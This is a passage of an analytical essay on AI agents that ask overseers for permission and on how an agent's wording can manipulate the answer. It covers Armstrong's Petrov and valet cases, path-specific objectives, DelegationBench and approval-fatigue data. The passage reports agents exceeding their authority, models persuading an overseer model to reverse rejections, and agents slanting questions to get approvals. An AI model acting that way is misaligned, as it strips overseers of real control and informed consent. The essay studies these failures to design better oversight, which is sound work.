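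When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no need for tests, hiding the decision made almost no difference. The effect is small compared with those in the wording experiments, perhaps because the readers were trained and examined the images themselves. Hiding the decision may not account for all of it. The first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also called back slightly fewer women when the second reader couldn't see theirs, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

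A second person who judges independently can also find things the first person missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers assessed separately. The first readers' decisions led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers' decisions led to another 82, but required calling back 612 more women.

The agent must not choose the second person, because it could then look for a Gory Gertrude, as in Armstrong's story. The agent may also be able to change what the second person sees. Dana's colleague can avoid the agent's wording by inspecting the server himself, but the agent could already have renamed the folder to "old backups".

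Designers can also let software draw the wording at random from a list that people have approved. This blocks premise 4, because the agent no longer picks the framing. Survey researchers use the same technique to find out whether wording matters. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports a survey in India in which people were randomly assigned a question about their chance of surviving or one about their chance of dying. About the same share of people answered each version. A firm that kept similar records of its approvals could find a wording that gets far more approvals than another and remove it from the list.

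Random wording doesn't restore the information that a slanted question loses. In the backup example, tossing a coin to choose between the leaning question and its mirror image is worth 2.9 at even odds, the same as asking either question alone and less than the neutral question's 4. But the coin toss does stop the agent's view from affecting the chance of a "yes", which it changed by 38 percentage points when agents chose the wording. The agent can still decide whether to ask, when to ask and which action to propose. If it can also draw a new wording after each refusal, randomizing will do little good.

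Finally, an agent could be required to put the same question in two opposed wordings. A "yes" to both is good evidence that the choice between them didn't decide the answer, which blocks premise 1 for those wordings. But showing both wordings to the same person may not produce a balanced answer. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only survival rates and people who saw both survival and death rates were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates. An agent that wanted the patient to have surgery might therefore be just as likely to get that answer by presenting both rates as by presenting only survival rates.

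It would be safer to give each wording to a different person. Suppose two people both know whether anyone needs the backups, react to wording as Dana does and answer independently. One gets the leaning question and the other its mirror image. If the deletion is as likely to be good as bad before they answer, then when they agree, they are about 99% likely to be right. They will disagree about 40% of the time, and then their answers give no evidence about whether to delete the files. Someone other than the agent should decide in advance what happens in those cases. The agent could still influence both answers by leaving the same fact out of both questions.

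### When independence makes the answer worse

An overseer who hasn't heard from the agent may not know the facts. Dana wrote her note in January and may not have known that the disk would be full by June or that the "spare" copies would by then be the only ones. If the agent follows her note, it acts on her judgment, but she would have judged differently if she had known more.

Designers can get both an independent answer and an informed one. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. People who made an estimate, saw an algorithm's assessment and then estimated again were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the assessment first and those who never saw it. Dana could likewise answer once before she reads the agent's case and again afterwards. The agent can influence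 her second answer, but anyone who compares the two can see how far she moved and ask her why. She could also get the facts from another source, such as the backup software's log.

Independence over a longer period creates a different problem, because people's values change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses several goals for an AI whose user's preferences may change, and some of them closely resemble the envelopes. The first envelope corresponds to judging everything by what the user wanted at the start. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later.

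The third envelope corresponds to judging by what the user would have come to want without the AI. This standard lets Charlie outgrow his old habits, but only as far as he would have without the chatbot. Helping him go further may be the whole point of therapy.

An AI with a goal it can't influence may also have a reason to influence the person. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The AI can't change the answer in the sealed envelope, but it can still harm him by acting on it. This hardly matters for a single decision about backups, but it could matter a great deal for an assistant that works with someone for years. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that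 many approaches to alignment share the underlying assumption, treating human preferences as one objective whose authority never changes.

The instruction also needs a definite meaning. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if the learning process is "asking a parent", somebody must define "asking" and "parent", and they leave that problem open. An agent could exploit a careless definition. In an earlier post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong imagines a powerful AI that replaces people with constructs that pass its programmed test for being human and give it favorable answers.

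The third envelope might be empty, because if nobody had switched on Dana's agent, people might not have asked her about the backups. The designers therefore need a default in which somebody does ask her, and they have to decide how that person would word the question. Their wording will frame the question, as the agent's would, but they can choose it before they know which answer the agent would prefer, so it will favour the agent's side only by accident.

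### Answers that people can still revise

A sealed answer is also hard to correct, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Armstrong and colleagues accept that designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance. They suggest looking for a compromise that is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

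The conflict is worst for corrections that the agent's own behaviour prompts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong folder and Dana tells it never to touch that kind of file again. The agent may disregard her complaint because, under the default, it would have asked its fixed question and deleted nothing, so she would have had no reason to complain.

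*Proper value learning through indifference* proposes a different solution, which leaves the answer open to influence but removes the agent's reason to influence it. When the agent's goal changes from *v* to *w*, its overall score becomes

w + E(v | v stays) − E(w | v becomes w)

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The second term pays the agent what it expected to achieve under its old goal, and the third takes away what it expects to achieve under the new one. The child who scores 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor would then have 10 subtracted in the first case and 1 in the second. It gains nothing by picking one parent over the other. This blocks premise 4, because the agent no longer prefers either answer.

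But the agent also has no reason to seek an answer, so designers have to supply that motive separately. A commenter objected that such an AI wouldn't resist a saboteur who changed its goal. Armstrong replied that the compensation would apply only to changes made in specified ways, such as certain conversations with certain people, and that the AI would resist any others. This restriction helps against sabotage, but it brings back the problem of defining "asking" and "parent".

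*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* combines the two ideas. Its agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change, so it has no reason to prevent people from changing it. If the process stops responding to sensible corrections, people can replace it with one that keeps the current reward function. This seems a better compromise than a permanently sealed envelope, because it protects ordinary answers from the agent and still lets people fix mistakes in how the agent learns from them. But it depends on assumptions that may fail, including that the agent's reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. For example, an agent might want to change its goal to convince others that it will cooperate.

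All of this becomes harder to justify as the agent gets better at prediction. If it could predict everything Dana knows and wants, designers who wanted only her information would lose nothing by letting it act on that prediction, as the counterfactual agent does when it goes directly to the money. They wouldn't need her to correct a perfect prediction either, so the only reason left to ask her would be her authority.

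A hypothetical answer can't provide that, as Chwang argued about surgery. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) makes the point about the counterfactual construction itself, calling it no use if people are meant to control the agent in the actual world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that agents who care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent to whether they try to avoid orders that express those preferences. Such an agent would care about Dana's instruction because she gave it, even if it had predicted the instruction exactly.

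An agent that respects Dana's authority still has a motive to get her actual "yes" if it thinks the deletion is right. Random wording and an independent second person limit how much it can influence her answer, but somebody still has to tell her what has happened on the server that morning, and usually only the agent knows.

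## Petrov and the two texts: choosing a question without aiming at the answer

An agent reporting on the server must choose its words, and it may be able to predict how each choice will affect Dana's answer. On the honest asking reply, both points are true and only premise 4 is false, because an agent can choose its words for their accuracy and relevance, whatever answer it expects. Armstrong doubted that a capable AI could do this, and he invented a case to show why.

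### An officer, two texts and a refusal

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of five nuclear missiles towards the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who saw the report, disobeyed orders and didn't pass it on. In Armstrong's version of the story, Petrov has an AI adviser. He thinks the attack pattern is unlikely and has decided not to tell his leaders. The AI asks whether he needs advice, and he asks for documentation about how detection computers malfunction. There are only a few minutes left, so the AI can start him on just one introductory text, A or B. It can predict that he will raise the alarm if he reads A and won't if he reads B. If it replies that it can't answer, he will also raise the alarm, because the conversation will have disrupted his thinking.

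Armstrong included the refusal because of a point Yudkowsky had made about corrigible AI, which helps people while leaving them in control and able to correct it. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might sometimes have no acceptable action and should then say so. But saying so to Petrov also changes his decision. The AI could have left his original decision alone only by never offering to help, and it has already offered.

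One reader suggested another way out: the AI should tell Petrov that its texts are inconclusive, which would tell him more than a bare refusal. This is good advice if the texts are inconclusive, but the message would still have a predictable effect. Another reader suggested predicting what Petrov would have said if someone had asked him, with plenty of time to think, how an AI should behave in this situation. That would keep the AI's own wishes about the alarm out of it, but somebody would have to decide how to word the question. Armstrong seems to be right that the AI has no neutral option.

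### Choosing a text by its merits

Christiano answered that Petrov has his own views about what makes a text good. Petrov wants it to make true claims, get to the point quickly and engage his sympathies only in ways he would endorse. He doesn't judge a text by the decision it will lead him to, since if he did, he wouldn't need to read it. The AI should choose the text that Petrov would consider better by these standards, rather than reason backwards from the text's effect on him.

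Christiano compared this with how a person thinks alone. When he faces a hard question, he picks the way of thinking about it that seems best, then accepts the conclusion because he trusts how he reached it. Someone who picks a conclusion first and then looks for a line of thought that leads to it isn't deliberating, because his mind is already made up. Petrov hasn't made up his mind in this sense, because he would rather do whatever he would choose after some thought than commit to either option now.

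Suppose text B is the more accurate one. An AI that follows Christiano's rule will give Petrov B whether or not it wants an alarm, so it passes the second check in the dependence test. Petrov's own knowledge and values still matter, because he would read B differently if he knew more about the satellites or cared more about obeying orders. For the same reason, Dana's agent should tell her that no other copies exist, since this is true and bears on her decision, even if the agent wants a "yes" and expects her to say "no" once she knows.

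### How much the standards leave open

Armstrong replied that people's preferences about how to deliberate are probably even less consistent than their preferences about outcomes. The AI would then have to choose among several versions of Petrov's standards, and that choice would determine what he did. Christiano didn't see why these standards would be undefined, since Petrov surely has views about which descriptions are accurate, useful and free of manipulation.

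Christiano is right about the clear cases, such as a text that contains falsehoods. But two honest texts can differ in ways that Petrov's standards don't rank. Suppose A scores 9 for completeness and 5 for brevity, while B scores 6 and 9. If both qualities count equally, B wins by 15 to 14. If completeness counts double, A wins by 23 to 21. An AI that wanted B could decide that brevity matters a great deal when time is short, and defend that choice without mentioning the alarm. Designers can prevent this by fixing the weights before the AI knows which text leads to which decision, though the weights they fix may be poor.

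Armstrong had already raised a similar problem in the example of the billionaire's valet. Armstrong says the valet would ideally ask which criteria the billionaire wants to use for his will before picking any photographs. But suppose the billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews were kind, and the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Whether the valet coaxes him might affect what the will says. Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is badly mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could try to serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was.

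In the hardest version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, animals, health or the billionaire's own community, and any of these would fit the billionaire's vague ideas. Armstrong concludes that, outside a few simple cases, an AI can't leave a person in control without working out what that person truly values. He then asks why we shouldn't have the AI act on those values directly once it has worked them out.

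The charity case is a serious problem for an AI that teaches people what to value, but a smaller one for an agent that asks permission. The billionaire has no settled view for the valet to consult, but Dana either needs last year's files or doesn't. Honest asking works best if the overseer's information and values exist before the conversation starts. If the conversation creates them, accuracy and relevance may not be enough to decide how to ask. Armstrong's final question also has an answer when the decision belongs to the overseer, because the agent needs her actual permission even if it has worked out what she wants.

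### What happens when nobody looks at the outcome

Armstrong also worried about where the conversation would lead if neither Petrov nor the AI paid attention to the conclusion. He thought the result might be a random walk, or that something hidden in the AI's standards might push Petrov in a particular direction. Christiano replied that people often work hard to reach the right answer to a problem without knowing it in advance, so they can't plan backwards from it. Another participant added that the process would be no more random than Petrov choosing a text for himself, reading it and making a decision.

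A random walk would still be better than collapse, because an overseer whom the AI influences at random may decide badly, but the AI hasn't made the decision for her. Armstrong says much the same about his own partial remedies, such as training an AI to give accurate answers, which at best turn its manipulation of people into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process".

Hidden pressure is more dangerous because it could push the same way every time. Suppose a company trains its agent on people's ratings of how clear its questions are, and people give higher ratings to questions they can answer with a quick "yes". The agent would learn a standard of clarity that favours approval. It would then choose its questions by their features, as an honest asker should, and still get too many approvals.

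Finally, Armstrong compared ignoring the outcome to other safety proposals that sound sensible but might allow everyone to die. In Petrov's case, an AI that follows Christiano's rule has to hand over text A if it is the better text, even if the AI expects a nuclear war to follow. A reader of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a later post that Armstrong developed with Rebecca Gorman, thought an AI should even take Petrov hostage if there were no better way to save people's lives. Armstrong agreed that saving the world was a clear case for interfering, but said he and others value a certain level of non-manipulation.

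An honest asker can still do a good deal to prevent a war. It can tell Petrov that it believes the signal is false and explain why, and he can weigh the argument knowing that it comes from the AI. But if he isn't persuaded, the AI can't get its way by choosing the other text. How much is lost through this restriction depends on how often the AI is right when the overseer is wrong. Designers confident that the AI would usually be right would have much less reason to make it defer to him.

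### Whose choice it is

One participant in the discussion of Petrov's case thought that Armstrong gave too much weight to the AI's foresight. If people can make real choices in a deterministic universe, Petrov can make a real choice that the AI has predicted. But if the AI compares the future in which he reads A with the one in which he reads B, and picks the one it prefers, the AI is making a choice as well. The participant proposed that the AI leave the outcome out of its decision. A separate reply added that this doesn't seem to need sophisticated technology, because the AI can decide by other features of the texts.

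Armstrong came close to this view himself. In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, he points out that knowing what Petrov decided doesn't make the decision any less free. He finds it more unsettling if Petrov would have decided differently after eating eggs that morning instead of porridge, and worse if somebody gave him porridge to get the decision he made. But a butler has to serve Petrov something or let him go hungry, and an AI butler might know the consequences of each breakfast. Armstrong concludes that the AI should know how its actions affect people's decisions but shouldn't take that influence into account when it acts. He adds that this still needs an exact definition.

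One reader objected that foresight usually makes people more responsible. Someone who gives a child what looks like a water gun, knowing that it fires a chemical round, is to blame for the deaths even though the child pulls the trigger. This is true, but the child doesn't know what the gun does, and an honest asker would have to tell the child. Another reader proposed that the butler tell Petrov how breakfast will affect him, so that he can resist the effect if he wants to. Dana's agent could warn her that people tend to approve requests that mention "out-of-date backups". The second reader conceded that a much more intelligent AI may not be able to explain everything it knows.

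The same discussion produced a test for manipulation. If a customer ends up with blue shoes whatever his tastes, the AI that advised him was probably manipulating him. Someone replied that the shop might have only blue shoes in stock. The customer's tastes make no difference in either case, but the dependence test can separate the two because it also checks whether the advice depends on what the adviser wants. An honest adviser would have told him about the stock even if it had wanted him to buy red shoes.

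### An honest adviser with poor judgment

Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, described an AI that misleads people without any hidden aim. It tells Christiano that he ought to think about whether to value a particular thing, because its best understanding of moral philosophy suggests that he should, and it offers to lay out the most important arguments on both sides. The AI is sincere, but it overrates some kinds of argument and underrates others. It also tries to make its arguments easy to understand, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. Christiano could question it at length, get honest answers, notice nothing wrong and end up convinced of something false. Wei Dai adds that the same could happen with a belief about facts or a choice of action.

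Christiano replied that people can also reach wrong moral conclusions on their own. He wanted an AI that helps people the way they want to be helped and leaves them no worse off than if they had reflected normally. He didn't expect it to eliminate moral error. Wei Dai thought that small mistakes about how people want their values to change could compound. Many people have only a vague idea of what changes they want, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine how their values change. He asked for an AI as competent at moral philosophy as at persuasion. Christiano agreed that this was a separate problem but considered it less urgent.

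Wei Dai's example shows that an agent can satisfy the honest asking reply and still fail the second check. Christiano's conclusion depends on how the adviser weighs the arguments, and another equally honest adviser would have led him to a different one. Dana's agent might sincerely believe that old backups hardly ever matter, and so write a short question that leaves out last year's accounts. If every copy of the agent has the same belief, Dana will get the same slanted question every time. An independent source of facts would help, because it might mention the accounts, but a designer can't fix the problem by improving the agent's motives.

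Rohin Shah argued that an AI's motives matter as well as the outcomes of its actions. Suppose the valet persuades the billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs. Shah thought this was acceptable if the valet did it because it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal, but not if it did it because it wanted charities that were easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, the valet would list the arguments it expected to convince the billionaire and ask him which he would endorse being convinced by. Shah admitted that nobody had a good definition of an AI's motives or a good way to test for bad ones, but he thought the problem looked tractable.

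His two valets might say exactly the same things, so nobody could tell them apart from a single transcript, but a long record might reveal a difference. Suppose half of the acceptable wordings favour a "yes" and half favour a "no", and whether the better wording favours "yes" or "no" doesn't depend on what the agent wants. About half the time, an honest agent would then choose a wording that favours the answer it wants. The chance that it would do so in all of ten requests is 1 in 1,024. But someone has to know which answer the agent wanted each time and which answer each wording favoured. Even then, Wei Dai's adviser could produce a suspicious record through honest error.

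### Asking the AI what it is trying to do

Christiano proposed a more direct check, asking the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI says that it wants him to believe X, he will tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't endorse, and it should change its behaviour. If it lies, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. The AI would then need many consistent lies to keep up the deception, which would be a much more blatant failure than a slanted conversation. Christiano hoped that tests like this could distinguish an AI that leaves people in control from one that is working hard to undermine their understanding.

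*Corrigibility* (2017) gives a reason to think that AI systems could learn to avoid misleading people, because judging whether a given plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a plan that does. It also says that an AI can predict that people don't want it to lie to them without having a very accurate model of their values, and that smarter systems should get better at such predictions.

Armstrong objected that it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers. If the valet were asked about its purpose, it could say that it wants to "allow you to write your will to the best of your abilities". That might be true even if the valet had put the best photographs of one grandnephew on top.

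The valet can get away with this because the question is so general. A better question would be "If you had expected these photographs to favour another nephew, would you still have chosen them?" This is the second check in the dependence test, put to the AI directly, and the manipulative valet can't truthfully say yes. Petrov could ask whether the AI would have given him the same text if he had been likely to react the opposite way. But this question works only if the AI knows why it made its choice, and it wouldn't expose Wei Dai's adviser, which could truthfully say yes. Petrov also has only a few minutes and has never seen the other text.

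In a later exchange, Wei Dai described an attacker who uses an AI to change someone's mind through what looks like a normal conversation. In Christiano's version of the attack, the AI generates several natural replies and always picks the one most likely to persuade the person, so no single reply looks odd. Christiano thought that an equally capable AI working for the victim would detect the pattern after a few replies. Petrov gets only one text, so there may be no pattern to detect.

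### Calculating as if the answer couldn't be moved

Honest asking requires a machine to know how its question will affect the answer and to leave that knowledge out of its choice. People find this difficult, but programmers can write it as a rule. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose one for what they call delicate state. This is any part of the world for which it is hard to write down the right goal and which deliberate manipulation can easily harm, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method works as follows:

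1. The designers draw a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows from the agent's action to the things it affects and from those things to the agent's reward. They mark the delicate part, *Z*.
2. They look for a path that runs from the action through *Z* to the reward. If there is one, the agent can have an incentive to control *Z* as a means to its reward.
3. They choose a default action, *ā*, and estimate the value *Z* would have if the agent took it. This value is written *Z_ā*.
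4. The agent scores each possible action *a* by the reward it would expect if *a* had all its usual effects except its effect on *Z*, which stays at *Z_ā*.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

In symbols, where U is the total reward, the score is

Score(a) = E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

The calculation contains no path from the action to *Z*, so the agent gains nothing by changing *Z*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, in diagrams of this kind, an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward.

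Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent that uses their method plans as if the person's position were fixed, so it sees no benefit in pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it notices and takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, without trying to cause them.

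The method also applies to Dana, again with invented numbers. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if the files get deleted and 1 point for asking a complete and accurate question. A slanted question gets a "yes" 90% of the time, while a complete one gets a "yes" 50% of the time. The default is a printed form that gets a "yes" 40% of the time.

| Question | Ordinary score | Score with Dana's answer held at the default |
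|---|---|---|
| slanted | 9 | 4 |
| complete and accurate | 6 | 5 |

The ordinary agent asks the slanted question, while the new agent asks the complete one. A different default would change both questions' scores by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect the choice here. But without the extra point for accuracy, the new agent would score both questions at 4 and might ask either. The method removes a bad reason for choosing a question, but designers still have to supply the good reasons Christiano had in mind.

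They also have to make the agent ask. Its calculation assumes that Dana gives permission 40% of the time whatever the agent does, so if asking has any downside, the agent will see no point in it. It also has no reason to correct her mistakes. If Dana wrongly believes that another copy exists, telling her the truth would improve her decision, but only by changing her mind, and the agent's calculation doesn't count that benefit.

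### Influence that remains

The agent's action still affects the real Dana. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a simulation of a system that recommends articles to ten types of user. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and an ordinary system gradually leads predictable users to develop even more predictable tastes. When users' preferences are treated as delicate, they drift less and the recommendations stay about as accurate. But the preferences still drift, as they do to some extent even when a program picks articles at random.

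The method therefore makes an agent safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of software that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their work. People rarely type that by accident, but it doesn't stop anyone who wants to do damage. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly robust against accidental influence. Answers to a single question may be less robust, since replacing "forbid" with "allow" changed many people's answers about speeches against democracy. An agent that chose its verbs without considering their effect could still influence Dana's answer.

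It can also be hard to say which effect the agent should ignore. Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, discuss a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who uses an expensive weapon, so that the new player will buy one. Designers could make the game's algorithm predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. This works if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that handles exactly like a cheap one. But if the weapon is a mace, watching the opponent both teaches the player to use it and makes him overrate it. The algorithm has no data on players who learned to use the mace without overrating it, so it can't separate the two effects on purchases. If it attributes the purchases to the new skill, it will keep pushing maces just as it did under its original goal.

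Dana's agent would face the same difficulty with "out-of-date backups". She learns from the phrase that the files are old, but it also makes them sound unimportant. Designers might want the agent to count the information and ignore the reassurance, but she always gets both.

Researchers who had developed the theory of these incentives agreed that an agent without an incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect. But the remedy does remove some manipulation. Another reader showed this with the example of a website that suggests five posts in turn and loses the user as soon as he doesn't click. He clicks on a cat post half the time. He clicks on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but if he does, he becomes so fond of pandas that he clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts bring an average of 2 clicks and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary system shows pandas.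 A system that ignores its effect on his tastes predicts only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

Designers also have to choose the default. An earlier proposal, conceived by Chris Olah and formalised by Jessica Taylor in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), avoided that choice by holding the ignored effect at whatever the agent's own behaviour would produce. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI earns points for making paperclips if nobody presses its shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. If it makes ten paperclips, a human presses the button, and it would then earn points only for shutting down. If it shuts down straight away, nobody presses the button, and it would then earn points only for making paperclips. The only stable solution is to choose between the two at random. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by taking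 the default from outside the agent's current plan, preferably from a way of behaving that people already trust. The counterfactual learner from the third envelope is a special case of their method, and both depend on somebody choosing that default well.

The rest of the method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers need a correct causal diagram and a way to observe what people believe, and they have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical question. Nobody has drawn such a diagram for everything a language model might say to an office manager, so developers mostly rely on written rules against manipulation and on tests of whether their models follow them.

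## Language-model agents that ask before they act

Current language-model agents often act without asking the user anything, in which case they have no question to slant. *DelegationBench* gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The models could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios, which gave a rough human standard.

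### When agents ask

Many of the scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can move a thumbnail to the trash in one version and delete it permanently in the other. Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. The drop was larger, 78 to 100 points, when the user hadn't requested the action. The students' votes for acting fell less in that case, from 81% to 53%.

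The models seemed less careful when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. In a follow-up, they received 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Every model asked less often than before, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The cause is unclear, because the task version also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission. Still, a designer who tests an agent by asking what it would do may badly overestimate how often it will consult anyone. This matters because, as *DelegationBench* reports, agents in another benchmark exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked first.

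Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of real use in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

When an agent in *DelegationBench* finished a task with a question, the user's reply was always "Yes, go ahead with that action." Of the 227 questions, 120 were plain requests for permission, and the agent then acted in 117 of those cases. The other 107 offered an alternative, asked about timing or mixed a request for permission with a request for information, so a bare "yes" didn't fully answer them. The agent still acted in 65 of those cases. If Dana's agent asks whether to delete the backups now or move them to another disk, and she types "yes", the agent decides what she has agreed to. But because the reply never varied, we can't tell from these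 exchanges whether the agents would have obeyed a refusal, or whether their wording would have swayed a person.

*DelegationBench* found that wording can have a large effect on models. When the same decision came in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2. These results don't show how Dana would respond to a reworded request, but they could matter where one model approves another's actions. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed models to influence an overseer model, and every model tested got the overseer to change some of its rejections to approvals.

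### A game about whether to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model how an agent and a human might learn when asking is worthwhile. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (carry out its planned action) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the planned action goes ahead, so the human can't stop an agent that doesn't ask.

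Their main result needs two assumptions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function Φ tracks whatever either player gains by changing its own behaviour. The value of the game to each player then splits into two parts:

V_AI = Φ + U_AI

V_H = Φ + U_H

Here U_AI depends only on what the human does, and U_H only on what the agent does. The other assumption is that U_H doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting, which means being asked brings the human no separate benefit.

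Suppose the agent does better by acting than by asking in some situation. Its payoff is the sum of Φ, which it shares with the human, and U_AI, which depends only on the human's behaviour. That behaviour hasn't changed, so U_AI is the same and Φ can't have fallen. The human's payoff is Φ plus U_H, and U_H hasn't fallen either, so an agent that gains by asking less can't harm the human by doing so.

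The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on its two assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the agent and the human the same reward, and then the theorem means only that whatever is good for one is good for the other. The second assumption also excludes much of what authority involves. If Dana values making the decision herself, she loses something each time the agent acts without asking, even if it chooses well.

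Overman and Bayati also allow the two players' interests to differ a little. If their values never differ by more than δ, the human is sure to benefit only when the agent gains more than 2δ by not asking. For example, if the agent's and Dana's valuations are never more than 3 points apart, an agent that gains 7 points by not asking also helps her, but one that gains 5 might harm her.

The agent's message can't shape the human's choice in this game, because "ask" has no content and the human chooses without seeing whether the agent has asked. The theorem therefore covers whether an agent asks but not how it asks. One could extend the game by letting the agent choose between a neutral "ask" and a slanted one, and letting the human read the message before choosing. The same algebra would show that a slant that helps the agent doesn't hurt the human, provided that the larger game still had a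 shared Φ and the slant did not itself lower U_H. But those conditions assume most of what is in dispute in the argument about collapse.

Overman and Bayati also trained two adapted copies of a language model to play the game on simulated tasks, one as the agent and one as the human. Both received the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. On tasks they hadn't seen, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, while the copy playing the human oversaw in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones. So models can learn when to ask, at least if their partner learns to pay attention at the same moments, which real overseers may not do.

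### Approval rates

Claude Code has traditionally asked users to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Some stop reviewing requests altogether. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy.

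A high approval rate alone doesn't show that deference has collapsed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A careful overseer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. An overseer who refuses 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but on average she catches only about one of the bad ones. Telling the two apart requires comparing each overseer's approval rate for good requests with her rate for bad ones.

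Agreement scores in *DelegationBench* can be similarly misleading. A crude keyword rule written for the paper agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, without responding to most of the features that were supposed to matter. The rule changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models changed theirs in 46% to 71%.

Anthropic has made part of the comparison by testing how often human approvers refuse a dangerous command. It paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it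 appeared after 50 or more prompts.

In the backup example, an overseer this inattentive would reduce the value of asking far more than a slanted question does. Suppose Dana approves 97% of good deletions and 86.4% of bad ones. These figures are a rough combination, since the first comes from real users and the second from the testers. At even odds, the value of asking her would be about 0.5, compared with 4 for the neutral question and 2.9 for the slanted one in the earlier calculation. If she caught only 5% of bad deletions, the value would be about 0.1.

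But Anthropic's experiment varied only the command, so it didn't test dependence. The command was obviously dangerous, so testers could notice it by paying attention, without any private knowledge. They also weren't working on their own projects. Dana might click through a hundred routine requests and still stop at one that mentions last year's accounts, because she knows about the audit.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may think harder about plans, but plans may also be wrong more often or leave more room for taste, so the two rates don't show which kind of approval depends more on the user's judgment. If people do think harder about plans, a designer could make approval depend more on their judgment by asking about fewer, larger decisions.

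Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. An automated classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic published this result to justify a change to its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

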